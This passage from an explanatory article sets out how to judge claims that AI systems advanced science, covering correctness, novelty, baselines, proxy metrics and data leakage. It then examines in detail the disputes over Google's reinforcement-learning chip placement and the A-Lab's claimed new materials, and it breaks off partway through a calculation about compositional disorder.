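# Disputed AI-for-science claims and the evidence evaluators should require

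## What is being claimed when an AI system is said to advance science?

AI for science is the use of artificial intelligence to produce scientific and technical results, such as a chip layout, a recipe for a new material, a mathematical proof or a faster algorithm. Since 2021, companies and universities have claimed that AI systems laid out chips better than engineers do, discovered new materials, solved open problems in mathematics and made researchers much faster. Other people have tried to check these claims, and found some to be correct, some overstated and some unsupported.

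The outcome matters to more people than the engineers and mathematicians involved. Evaluators at AI companies, governments and independent groups use announced discoveries as part of their evidence when judging how far AI systems can automate AI research. They may call for costly precautions too early if they accept a false announcement, or too late if they dismiss a sound one.

### Five claims in one announcement

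A typical announcement packs a good deal into a few words. Take the launch page for two versions of one model, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported there that in testing the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and, in 30 hours, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. A reader of such a list can easily come away believing five different things about each item:

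- Correctness: the result is true, or works as stated.
- Novelty: the result was unknown to science, and not merely unknown to the system or its makers.
- Superiority: the result beats the best existing method. (This means little for a proof and a great deal for a chip.)
- Autonomy: the AI system did the work without decisive human choices, hints or corrections.
- Generality: the success reflects an ability that would show again on other problems, and was not one lucky hit.

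An invented example helps distinguish these claims. A company called Northlight announces that its AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks, has discovered a better way to fast-charge batteries. The agent's schedule varies the current and briefly rests the battery at half charge. After 1,000 fast charges, the batteries keep 90% of their capacity, compared with 84% for the best rival schedule.

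Correctness could be the only claim that fails. If a badly calibrated instrument read too high and the batteries really keep 87%, the published figure is wrong. But 87% is still better than 84%, the schedule is still new, and the agent still worked by itself and does equally well on other problems.

The figure may be right but the novelty claim wrong, because a 2009 doctoral thesis described the pause at half charge that Northlight presents as its discovery. The agent's version still outperforms the one in the thesis. The superiority claim fails if Northlight overlooked a carmaker's schedule that keeps 93%. The autonomy claim fails if the agent proposed four hundred schedules and an engineer with twenty years' experience picked the three worth testing. That would not make the schedule any worse, and the agent and engineer together may do as well on the next problem. The generality claim fails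 if Northlight gave its agent forty problems and thirty-nine produced no useful result.

The five claims are not fully independent, since a large enough measurement error would also invalidate the superiority claim. But one often holds when another fails, so *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends reporting correctness, novelty, autonomy, human intervention and generality separately, along with nine other qualities. A single score would hide the trade-offs between them. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) argues for judging novelty one contribution at a time, because most papers, even those that experts consider highly original, contain some contributions that are not new. Automated research systems commonly check a whole proposal at once, by searching a literature database and asking a language model whether anything found there is too similar. Such a check could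 pass Northlight's schedule as a whole and overlook the thesis.

Which of the five matters depends on who is asking. A battery maker needs correctness and superiority and has no reason to care whether an engineer helped. For someone judging whether AI can automate research, autonomy and generality matter most, and these are hard to judge from a finished result. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) warns that readers easily mistake polished output for autonomy. Even when the prompt is only "solve this", people may have used their expertise to choose the problem, train the model or verify the answer.

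### Reproduction, replication and reanalysis

Scientists check one another's work in several ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that disciplines use the main terms for these checks in different and sometimes contradictory senses.

Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether it gives the same numbers. An outsider would run Northlight's analysis program on its recorded measurements and check whether the result is 90%. The National Academies expect a near-exact match in many such cases. A match establishes correctness only in a narrow sense, because it confirms that the figure follows from the data and the code, and a result based on the badly calibrated instrument would still pass. If Northlight had also released its measurements of the rival schedule, the outsider could check the arithmetic behind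 the superiority claim, but not whether Northlight had picked the right rival.

Replication means repeating a study with new code, data or experiments to see whether its conclusion holds. (The National Academies use the word more narrowly, for studies that collect their own data.) Here, a second laboratory would buy batteries, build its own test rig and run the schedule. That would expose the faulty instrument, and if the laboratory also ran the carmaker's schedule, it would properly test the claim of superiority. Replication can also test claims of autonomy and generality, but only if the second team can run the agent itself on new problems without human guidance, which is impossible when a company keeps its system private. Replication is often a matter of degree, so a second laboratory that measures 88% has replicated most of the result.

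Reanalysis means analyzing the original study's published data again. A critic might find that Northlight left out the batteries that died early, and that including them lowers the average to 83%. Reanalysis tests correctness, and also superiority if the data cover the rival. It doesn't require a laboratory, but any errors in the original measurements carry over.

None of these methods settles novelty, which requires a literature search, preferably by someone who knows the more obscure work. A finished schedule also doesn't show how many suggestions an engineer discarded or how many other problems the agent failed to solve. To assess autonomy and generality, a checker who cannot run the system needs records of the instructions people gave, the corrections they made and the attempts that failed.

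### Baselines, proxy metrics and data leakage

Three technical ideas come up in nearly every dispute over such claims.

A baseline is the existing method that researchers compare a new one against. Suppose a program plans delivery routes 30% shorter than the ones drivers choose by habit, and the planning software that other delivery firms already use produces routes just as short. The 30% figure is accurate, but it comes from comparing the program with a weak baseline.

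A proxy metric is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The outcome that matters here is how much more useful work the engineer got done, and Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates that gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company still took the figure as a sign of acceleration, which is reasonable because a proxy can be right about the direction of a change even when it is badly wrong about the size.

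Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches a model before or during the test. Suppose researchers train a model on text that includes a 2025 review article listing the outcomes of chemistry experiments from 2024, then ask it to predict those outcomes. A high score would reflect memory and give little reason to expect good predictions about experiments that nobody has run. Leakage can also occur when an agent with web access finds the answers during the test. It most weakens claims of generality, but it can also invalidate claims of novelty, because a system that recites an answer from its training text hasn't discovered anything.

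### Evaluators and the decisions that rest on them

Evaluators of AI research automation work in three kinds of organisation, one of which is the AI developers themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, oversees the company's safety rules and recommends safeguards. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Amazon's staff tested the model against the company's threshold for automated AI research, using RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks.

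Government institutes such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models, but their coverage is patchy. A critical forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, reports that both institutes examined the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that the American one also looked at biological risks, but that no outside body evaluated the model's capacity for AI self-improvement.

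METR, an independent nonprofit, wrote the RE-Bench tasks and assesses models for several developers, with varying access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on earlier trends and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten business days. Epoch AI, an independent research group, studies trends from the outside. To find out whether progress had sped up, it fitted several curves to past results on four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted results held back from the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures.

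These judgements matter because the large developers have tied their precautions to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer takes stated measures. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated "High" for a dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" rating requires safeguards while the model is still in development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) links its threshold for automated AI research to ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of critical development work and outside review, though Anthropic describes many of its safety goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

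GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks of this kind began as voluntary documents and have since served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore inform regulators as well as the company that made it.

The decisions are seldom clear-cut. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. No single test score triggered the change. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based its statement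 on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

### Discoveries as evidence

A result in another field can bear directly on AI research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving algorithms, had made one important calculation in its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. More often, people infer that a system that does original work in number theory with little help might also do original work on training methods. That inference depends on the claims of autonomy and generality. A correct, new and useful theorem supports it only weakly if a mathematician supplied the main idea.

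Evaluators use announcements partly because the alternatives are poor. One alternative is to give a model an unsolved problem and wait for a new result, but METR's *Q* (2026) lists the difficulties: which problem to choose, possible leakage, how much computing time to allow, and how work is divided between the model, the software around it and human experts. METR instead collected the public record of discoveries and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. By August, reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. For curl, a widely used program for transferring data, they went from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but seven long-running series on algorithm efficiency had shown no clear change.

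Counting discoveries also relies on imperfect proxies. Twelve of the fifteen curl vulnerabilities with a mark of AI involvement were low severity. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but METR warned against treating that as a count of discoveries. Evaluators therefore have to examine what each announcement establishes.

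Many of these claims will turn out to be wrong in some respect without anyone having lied. The National Academies note that a failed replication may reveal an unknown effect or a hidden source of variation, and that less welcome causes include simple mistakes, flawed methods, bias and fraud. Researchers naturally spend far more time tuning their own method than the baseline they compare it with. Chemists may not know that a metallurgist solved their problem decades ago. If forty teams try a system and only the one that succeeds announces its result, the public gets a false picture of how reliable the system is, even though every team behaved honestly.

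Evaluations of AI research also go wrong through ordinary faults of method. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, in part because a staff survey had too small a sample and overly coarse questions. Access to better evidence does not guarantee agreement either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive confidential material, but much of it had several plausible readings, and both they and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain. A failed replication does not show that a claim was dishonest, because a critic would need evidence of what the people who made the claim knew at the time.

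## Did Google's reinforcement learning lay out chips better than existing methods?

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that an AI system could arrange the parts of a computer chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Most of the authors worked at Google, which later named the system AlphaChip and has used its layouts in several generations of its own processors. The long argument that followed is mainly about whether the system beats the methods that chip designers already had.

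Google's reinforcement learning generally does not lay out public chip designs better than existing methods. In the most thorough outside test, a commercial program on sale since 2019 produced shorter wiring than Google's system on every design, and took at most two hours rather than days. Google's own designs remain private, and the company and its critics give sharply different accounts of them.

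### How the system places a chip's components

A block of a modern chip contains a modest number of large components called macros, most of which are memories, and a huge number of tiny ones called standard cells. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that they do not overlap and the cells and wires fit well around them. Long wires slow signals and waste power, and if too many wires crowd into one area, the block may be impossible to finish.

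Measuring a layout properly takes hours, because a program has to place every cell and route every wire. Placement programs therefore use quick estimates. They usually estimate wire length by the half-perimeter, which is the width plus the height of the smallest box that encloses all the points a wire must connect. For points at (1,1), (4,3) and (2,6), the box is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.

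Google's method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. One round of training goes as follows:

1. A partitioning program groups the standard cells into clusters. In Google's one public test block, this turns 83,000 cells into 799 clusters.
2. The software divides the block's area into a coarse grid.
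3. The agent, a neural network that takes in the web of connections, puts the macros one at a time onto the centres of grid cells.
4. A separate routine places the clusters. It treats each connection as a spring that pulls the connected parts together.
5. The software computes a proxy cost for the layout, and the agent's reward is the negative of that cost.

The reward is

*R* = −(*W* + λ*D* + γ*C*)

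where *W* is the estimated wirelength, *D* measures how densely the components are packed, *C* measures how congested the wiring would be, and λ and γ are weights. With both weights at 0.5, a layout of the public test block with *W* = 0.092, *D* = 0.509 and *C* = 0.829 has a proxy cost of 0.761. Wirelength makes up only about an eighth of that total, and signal timing does not enter the formula at all.

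After many rounds, the software keeps the best macro positions, and a commercial program places the individual cells and routes the wires. Groeneveld diagrammed the whole sequence for a 2022 conference talk. His diagram includes a further step, in which simulated annealing, a much older method, refines the agent's layout.

The agent can also be pre-trained. For the *Nature* paper, Google trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the company's own AI chip, before giving it new blocks. The six-hour figure excludes this pre-training.

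### The claims and the baselines

Mirhoseini and colleagues described their layouts as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Their main evidence was a table comparing results on five private TPU blocks from the agent, human engineers and RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges pushing one another apart. The agent had the smallest worst-case timing violation on all five blocks, but it used less wire than the engineers on only three and less than RePlAce on only two.

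The paper also compared the agent with simulated annealing, but only on the proxy cost. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, starts from some layout and makes random changes. At first it accepts many changes that make the layout worse, so that it does not get stuck, and then it accepts steadily fewer of them.

In conference slides from the same year, Goldie and Mirhoseini reported results for one TPU block. Human experts had spent six to eight weeks on a layout that used 57.07 metres of wire. The reinforcement learning method took 24 hours and used 55.42 metres, 2.9% less, with about the same number of design-rule errors. On that evidence, the time saved was much more impressive than the gain in quality. But weeks of human work are a slow baseline if a commercial program can do the job in an hour.

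### The internal study

Some of the earliest doubts came from inside Google. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager whose job included evaluating the project, wrote *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* (2022) with colleagues and outside co-authors. Google declined to publish the paper, but it leaked. Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) gives the fullest account of it.

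The group had access to Google's internal code and ran it on 20 TPU blocks and on 17 public circuits from IBM that placement researchers have used since 2004. They also improved Google's annealing baseline, which could already swap, shift and mirror macros, by letting it move a macro to a new spot, shuffle several at once, and begin from a more sensible layout. With equal computing time and the same proxy cost, annealing typically beat the agent. On the IBM circuits, the agent did roughly 20% worse on estimated wirelength, and on one of them it needed 44.1 units of wire against RePlAce's 27.5. Pre-training the agent made little difference.

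*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) rejected the study. A Google review committee had concluded in 2022 that the study's claims "are not scientifically backed by the experiments". The three researchers had given the committee one-line scripts with which the agent did much better than the draft reported and beat the improved annealing. They still do not know how the critics got their numbers. Both sets of results rest on private blocks, so outsiders cannot tell who was right about the TPU. But the IBM circuits are public, and a second team that later tested them with its own annealing program reached the same conclusion as the study.

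### The San Diego test of 2023

That team worked at the University of California, San Diego, under Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng. In January 2022 Google had released code called Circuit Training, which it said reproduced the paper's methodology. But Google kept the TPU data private, did not include the annealing code, and supplied two important parts only as compiled programs that outsiders could not read. Strict reproduction was therefore impossible, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) attempted a replication in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They reverse engineered the hidden parts, asked Google engineers many questions, and tested the method on new designs.

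The main test designs were three public processors, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool, each in two chip technologies. Human experts and simulated annealing beat Google's agent in most cases. In one comparison, according to Markov's summary, the agent ran for 32.31 hours, annealing for 12.5 hours, and a commercial placer from the software company Cadence for 0.05 hours (three minutes).

Patrick Madden of Binghamton University added the team's results to a chart he has kept for more than twenty years, which averages wirelength over 18 chip designs. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reported in November 2024 that, with RePlAce as the baseline at 1.00, annealing scored 1.17 and Google's method scored 1.35, or 35% more wire than RePlAce.

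### Google's objections and the second test

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego team had not run Google's method as the *Nature* paper described it. Cheng and Kahng's group then repeated the work with the objections in mind. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| | 2023 test | Update | Google's own setup |
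|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | None | Google's released model | 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks |
| Processes collecting experience | 26 | 256 | 512 |
| Graphics processors for training | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Training iterations | 200 | Up to 400 | 200 suggested in its code guide |
| Chip technology | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm | 7 nm or smaller |

The most serious objection was the lack of pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared the 2023 test to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The San Diego team had said in 2023 that nobody outside Google could repeat the pre-training, because the 20 blocks were private and Google had not released the code for it. Goldie and colleagues disagreed about the code, arguing that pre-training only means running the method on several examples in turn. In August 2024 Google released a version of the agent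 already trained on 20 TPU blocks, and the update used that version.

Cheng and colleagues still used half as many collecting processes and graphics processors as Google. They defended this by citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers, which indicated that extra collecting processes speed up training without improving the final layout, and which recommended using eight graphics processors. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper against them, because the quality of its results rose with the number of graphics processors. The paper tested no more than eight, so nobody has published evidence on whether sixteen would do better.

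Goldie and colleagues had also examined the training curves for four of the 2023 designs and found that training had stopped too early or gone wrong on all four. The update doubled the number of iterations, kept the best layout from any point in the run, and restarted a failed run at least twice before abandoning it. Some runs still failed, and identical runs on the same machine could differ in whether they converged.

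The complaint about old technology has a physical basis. Below 10 nanometres, factories usually print each layer in several passes, and wiring becomes congested at lower densities. The update added ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and converted Google's public Ariane block, which uses a real 7-nanometre process. These additions only partly answer the complaint, because no factory makes chips in ASAP7 and Google's block came without the timing and layout information needed for full routing.

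The team also left out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for placing the clusters, because they wanted to test the 2021 claims and not a later mixture of methods. The update is therefore a fair test of the *Nature* paper but a less complete test of AlphaChip as a customer would use it today.

### Results after full routing

For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues used Cadence's software to place all the cells and route all the wires in every layout, so that they could compare finished layouts as well as proxy costs. The table shows three of their nine cases, with the pre-trained version of Google's agent. Total timing violation is the sum of the amounts by which signals arrive late. Lower is better for every measure.

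| Design and measure | Google's agent | Annealing | RePlAce | Commercial placer | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (7 nm): routed wire, m | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Ariane: total timing violation, ns | 105.0 | 141.1 | 124.0 | 146.1 | 81.8 |
| Ariane: proxy cost | 0.950 | 0.928 | 1.266 | 1.233 | 1.461 |
| BlackParrot (45 nm): routed wire, m | 33.2 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
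| BlackParrot: total timing violation, ns | 1,486.5 | 3,012.8 | 868.0 | 356.2 | 321.9 |
| BlackParrot: proxy cost | 0.970 | 0.878 | 1.151 | 1.024 | 1.263 |
| MemPool (45 nm): routed wire, m | 112.5 | 115.2 | 113.3 | 102.9 | 107.6 |
| MemPool: total timing violation, ns | 32.1 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 11.9 |
| MemPool: proxy cost | 1.108 | 1.175 | 1.693 | 1.581 | 1.715 |

Google's agent wins some of these comparisons, so the claim that annealing simply beats it is incomplete. On Ariane, the agent used less wire than the human expert and had smaller timing violations than all three rival programs. On MemPool, it used less wire than annealing and RePlAce. Over all nine cases, annealing used less wire than the agent in seven and had a lower proxy cost in six. The agent had smaller total timing violations in six cases by the paper's count, or five by the figures in its table.

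The results for the commercial placer, which used less wire than the agent in all nine cases, are harder to dismiss. Goldie and colleagues had objected that the 2023 test compared their method with closed-source software released years later, and that the software might have borrowed from their method. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran three versions of the placer on Ariane, including two that predate the *Nature* paper. The two older versions needed about 0.88 metres of wire, slightly more than the newest but well below the agent's 1.01.

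The agent used far more computing time than the other methods. On BlackParrot, it used 21,507 processor-hours, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, as Google's paper did. Annealing used 896, the commercial placer 2.64 and RePlAce 0.31.

The objection about pre-training had merit. On BlackParrot, an agent trained from scratch needed 47.8 metres of wire, while one that started from Google's released model needed 33.2. The 2023 test had therefore understated what the method could do on at least some designs. But even with pre-training, the method still did worse than all four rivals. On Ariane, pre-training made almost no difference to wire length.

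The best evidence that the San Diego team didn't run the method badly in some other way comes from Google's own Ariane block. Google had published a proxy cost of 0.787 for it. The team got 0.772 when training from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, both slightly better than Google's figure. Annealing reached 0.750 in about a fifth of the time. When the team combined four copies of the block into a larger test with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, and the pre-trained agent took 189 hours to reach a layout that annealing beat in 10.

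Proxy cost was also a poor guide to layout quality on MemPool. The agent had the lowest proxy cost, slightly below annealing's. The commercial placer's was over 40% higher than the agent's, yet its layout had 8.5% less wire and almost no timing violations. Cheng and colleagues tested the proxy by ranking 30 of the agent's Ariane layouts by proxy cost and by final quality. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated, the agreement was 0.40 for wire, 0.32 for power and only 0.09 for total timing violation. Goldie and colleagues had pointed out that an earlier version of this study kept only low-cost layouts. The new version does too, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Goldie and colleagues also argued that a weak proxy can still be useful, since language models learn a great deal from guessing the next word. That is a reasonable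 defence of training on a proxy, but it gives no reason to expect better timing from an agent whose reward leaves timing out, and the *Nature* paper's results looked strongest on timing.

### The undisclosed starting positions

One criticism has weakened over time. Before Google's code ran, a commercial program had given every component a rough position, and the code used these positions when grouping cells into clusters. The *Nature* paper did not mention this step. The 2023 test suggested that using these positions improved important measures by 7–10%, so the commercial program might account for part of the agent's results.

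Goldie and colleagues answered that the agent never sees the rough positions. They objected that the San Diego team had removed the positions by placing every component at a single point, which produced useless clusters. In their own test on one TPU block, they ran without the rough positions, and the wirelength improved slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133. A reader of *Communications of the ACM* noted that this block was sparsely filled, at about 24% density, which makes a bad layout hard to produce.

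When the San Diego team repeated their experiment for the update, with Google's newer code and longer training, the effect disappeared. Ariane needed 1.03 metres of wire with the rough positions and between 0.95 and 0.99 metres without them. The team reported that this differed from their earlier finding. Google should have described the step in 2021, but there is no longer good evidence that the agent's performance depended on it.

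### The argument from Google's own chips

Goldie and colleagues' strongest argument is that Google used the layouts in its chips. They list 10 in the TPU v5e, sent for manufacture in 2020, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the next generation, and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. The engineers who chose them were responsible for a project worth billions of dollars and could have used human layouts or commercial tools. A mistake would have cost far more than a research paper was worth. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the engineers' trust, even after the agent was beating human experts on the measures that mattered. If the layouts had been worse, adoption should have stalled after the first chip, but the agent's share of the blocks and its lead over the human experts both grew with each TPU generation. The chipmaker MediaTek has since said that it extended the method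 for its own chips.

In a blind test in May 2020, engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had made each layout. Google's agent beat one leading commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties.

All this makes it very likely that the method produces good layouts for Google. Markov suggested that the company might be using an inferior in-house method on unimportant blocks out of loyalty to its own product, but he offered no evidence, and this is a strained explanation for 57 layouts in four chips.

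Deployment says much less about superiority in general. Google has published no measurements showing how much better any finished chip became. It has not named the commercial tools in the blind test, because their licences forbid public comparisons, so nobody outside can check whether the engineers set them up well. The blind test also did not include a strong version of annealing, which might have earned the same place in the TPU if someone had offered it. (How far anyone should credit evidence that a company withholds is a question for a later section.)

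Both bodies of evidence may be right. Successive versions of a TPU block resemble one another, and follow-up work by Google's researchers found that pre-training improved quality most when it used an earlier version of the same design. An agent pre-trained on last year's TPU could do very well on this year's and poorly on an unfamiliar processor. Markov himself considered this a valid use of the method, though not one that the paper described. If that is the explanation, Google has a useful tool for its own product line, but the claim that the method works on chips in general does not hold.

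### The journals, the lawsuit and the interests

Kahng reviewed the paper for *Nature* and then wrote the journal's accompanying commentary, in which he said the results could "seem magical" to experienced chip designers and predicted that the industry would try to replicate them. *Nature* retracted the commentary in September 2023 because Kahng had changed his assessment of the work, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

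The same week, *Nature* warned readers in a note on the paper that its performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. A year later the editors removed the note and published an addendum by the authors, which described the use of starting positions and introduced the name AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues quote a letter in which a *Nature* editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". The paper has not been retracted, which counts in the authors' favour on the question of misconduct. But the outcome does not settle how well the method performs, because the addendum added results for only one more private TPU block and none for the public designs that critics had asked for.

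Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. His *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) accused the company of wrongful termination and of breaking California's whistleblower law. It also alleged that Google had misrepresented the research while negotiating a large cloud-computing deal. Goldie and colleagues point to a sworn statement by a Google investigator, who recalled Chatterjee saying that he suspected fraud but had no evidence. In July 2023 a judge tentatively refused to dismiss the case (Bloomberg, *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead*, 2023). The two sides settled in May 2024 without a court ruling on whether the research was sound.

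Markov's critique contains no new experiments and draws mainly on the internal study and the 2023 San Diego test, which it treats as independent studies that corroborate each other. Goldie and colleagues revealed that Markov was a co-author of the internal study and a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that the critique disclosed neither fact. Its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), later attached an expression of concern about "the content and transparency of disclosure". According to Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*, the notice was still in place and the investigation still open in 2026. Markov's accusations of cherry-picking and misreporting therefore deserve caution, but other sources confirm his technical points about the proxy cost and the excluded pre-training time.

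Almost everyone involved has something to gain. Google sells computing on the chips in question, and AlphaChip's core developers have since founded Ricursive, a chip-design company based on the same ideas. On the other side, Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to beat in its *Nature* paper, and Kahng has written a textbook with Markov. Chatterjee was seeking damages. The San Diego results are easier to trust than the rest because the team published its code, data and scripts, and other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, independently replicated its annealing results.

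Google could do the same for its own side. In 2024 *Communications of the ACM* asked the company and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, for benchmark results, but they supplied none. That December the magazine's editor-in-chief invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical reply for peer review. Some of the *Nature* authors had tested the method on public contest designs in a 2021 follow-up paper, but those designs have only a few macros each. By 2026 they had still not published a comparison with earlier methods on the public designs their critics use, which are larger and have many more macros.

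## Did the A-Lab and GNoME discover new materials?

In November 2023, *Nature* published two papers that seemed to bring materials discovery close to automation. Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

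The A-Lab probably made most of the compounds it reported, at least in a loose sense of "made". But there is no good evidence that more than one or two of them were new to science, and its team no longer claims that they were. A 2026 *Author Correction* changed the paper's title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, replacing "novel" with "inorganic". GNoME's list is far too long to test in a laboratory, but chemists who examined parts of it found that many entries were slight variations on known crystals.

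Both disputes turn on the same technical point, which is whether different atoms in a crystal take fixed places or share them at random.

### Predicting a crystal from its energy

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. To predict a new one, researchers propose an arrangement and calculate its energy, usually with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons. The proposed crystal must have a lower energy than any mixture of other compounds with the same atoms in the same proportions, or it will tend to break down into such a mixture.

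Take Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel that was one of the A-Lab's targets. The same atoms could form two simpler oxides:

3 MgO + NiO → Mg₃NiO₄

Szymanski and colleagues calculated that the reaction forming Mg₃NiO₄ releases 11 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. The compound should therefore form, although this is little energy to drive the reaction.

Researchers make this comparison for many compounds at once by plotting each compound's energy against its composition and joining the lowest points so that no point lies below the lines. These lines form the convex hull. A compound on the hull counts as stable, and one slightly above it may still survive once made. The A-Lab team accepted targets on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it.

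This definition of "stable" has two limits. The hull is based only on compounds that researchers have already calculated, so adding a new compound can push an old one off it. The energies also apply at absolute zero, whereas the A-Lab heated many of its powders to around 1,000 °C.

### Identifying a powder with X-rays

To find out what a powder contains, chemists shine X-rays on it and record the angles at which strong beams emerge. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart produce a peak where

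λ = 2*d* sin θ

where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays and 2θ is the angle through which they turn. The positions of the peaks therefore give the distances between layers. Their heights depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

A structure can't be read directly from a diffraction pattern, so an analyst guesses which compounds are present. A program then adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This procedure is called Rietveld refinement. A good match shows that the guess is compatible with the data, but another structure may match just as well.

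For that reason, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that anyone who claims a new material must show that it explains the pattern better than the known compounds that the same ingredients could plausibly form. The chemists, from Princeton University and University College London, also want a separate measurement of which elements the material contains.

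### Compositional disorder in Mg₃NiO₄

The A-Lab took its targets from a database in which each position in a crystal holds one definite atom. Real crystals are often less ordered. Two metals of similar size and charge may be distributed at random over the same regular set of positions, which is called compositional disorder.

The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ is ordered. It has the framework of table salt, with nickel at the corners of each repeating cube and magnesium at the centres of the faces. Layers in which half of the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers in which all of them are magnesium. In a disordered version, every metal position has a 75% chance of holding magnesium, so all the layers are alike on average.

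X-rays can distinguish the ordered crystal from the disordered one. In the ordered crystal, matching layers are about 4.2 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which produces a peak at 21.1°. The disordered crystal has another matching layer halfway between these, so the waves from successive layers cancel and the peak disappears.

Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in the A-Lab's data. The rest of the pattern fitted a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a material that chemists have studied for many years. The size of the repeating cube supports this reading. Its edge is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and in a mixture it falls between the two in proportion to the composition. The product measured 4.203, so the share of magnesium among the metal atoms was about

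(4.203 − 4.172) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.74

The recipe specified a proportion of 0.75, and the ingredients combined in the right proportions but without the predicted order. The A-Lab team's corrected supplement lists a 1992 paper that reported the disordered material with exactly this composition.

A rough calculation shows why the disorder is unsurprising. Random mixing raises a crystal's entropy, and heat favours high entropy. For an ideal three-to-one mixture, the advantage per atom is

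−½*kT* (¾ ln ¾ + ¼ ln ¼) ≈ 31 meV at 1,000 °C

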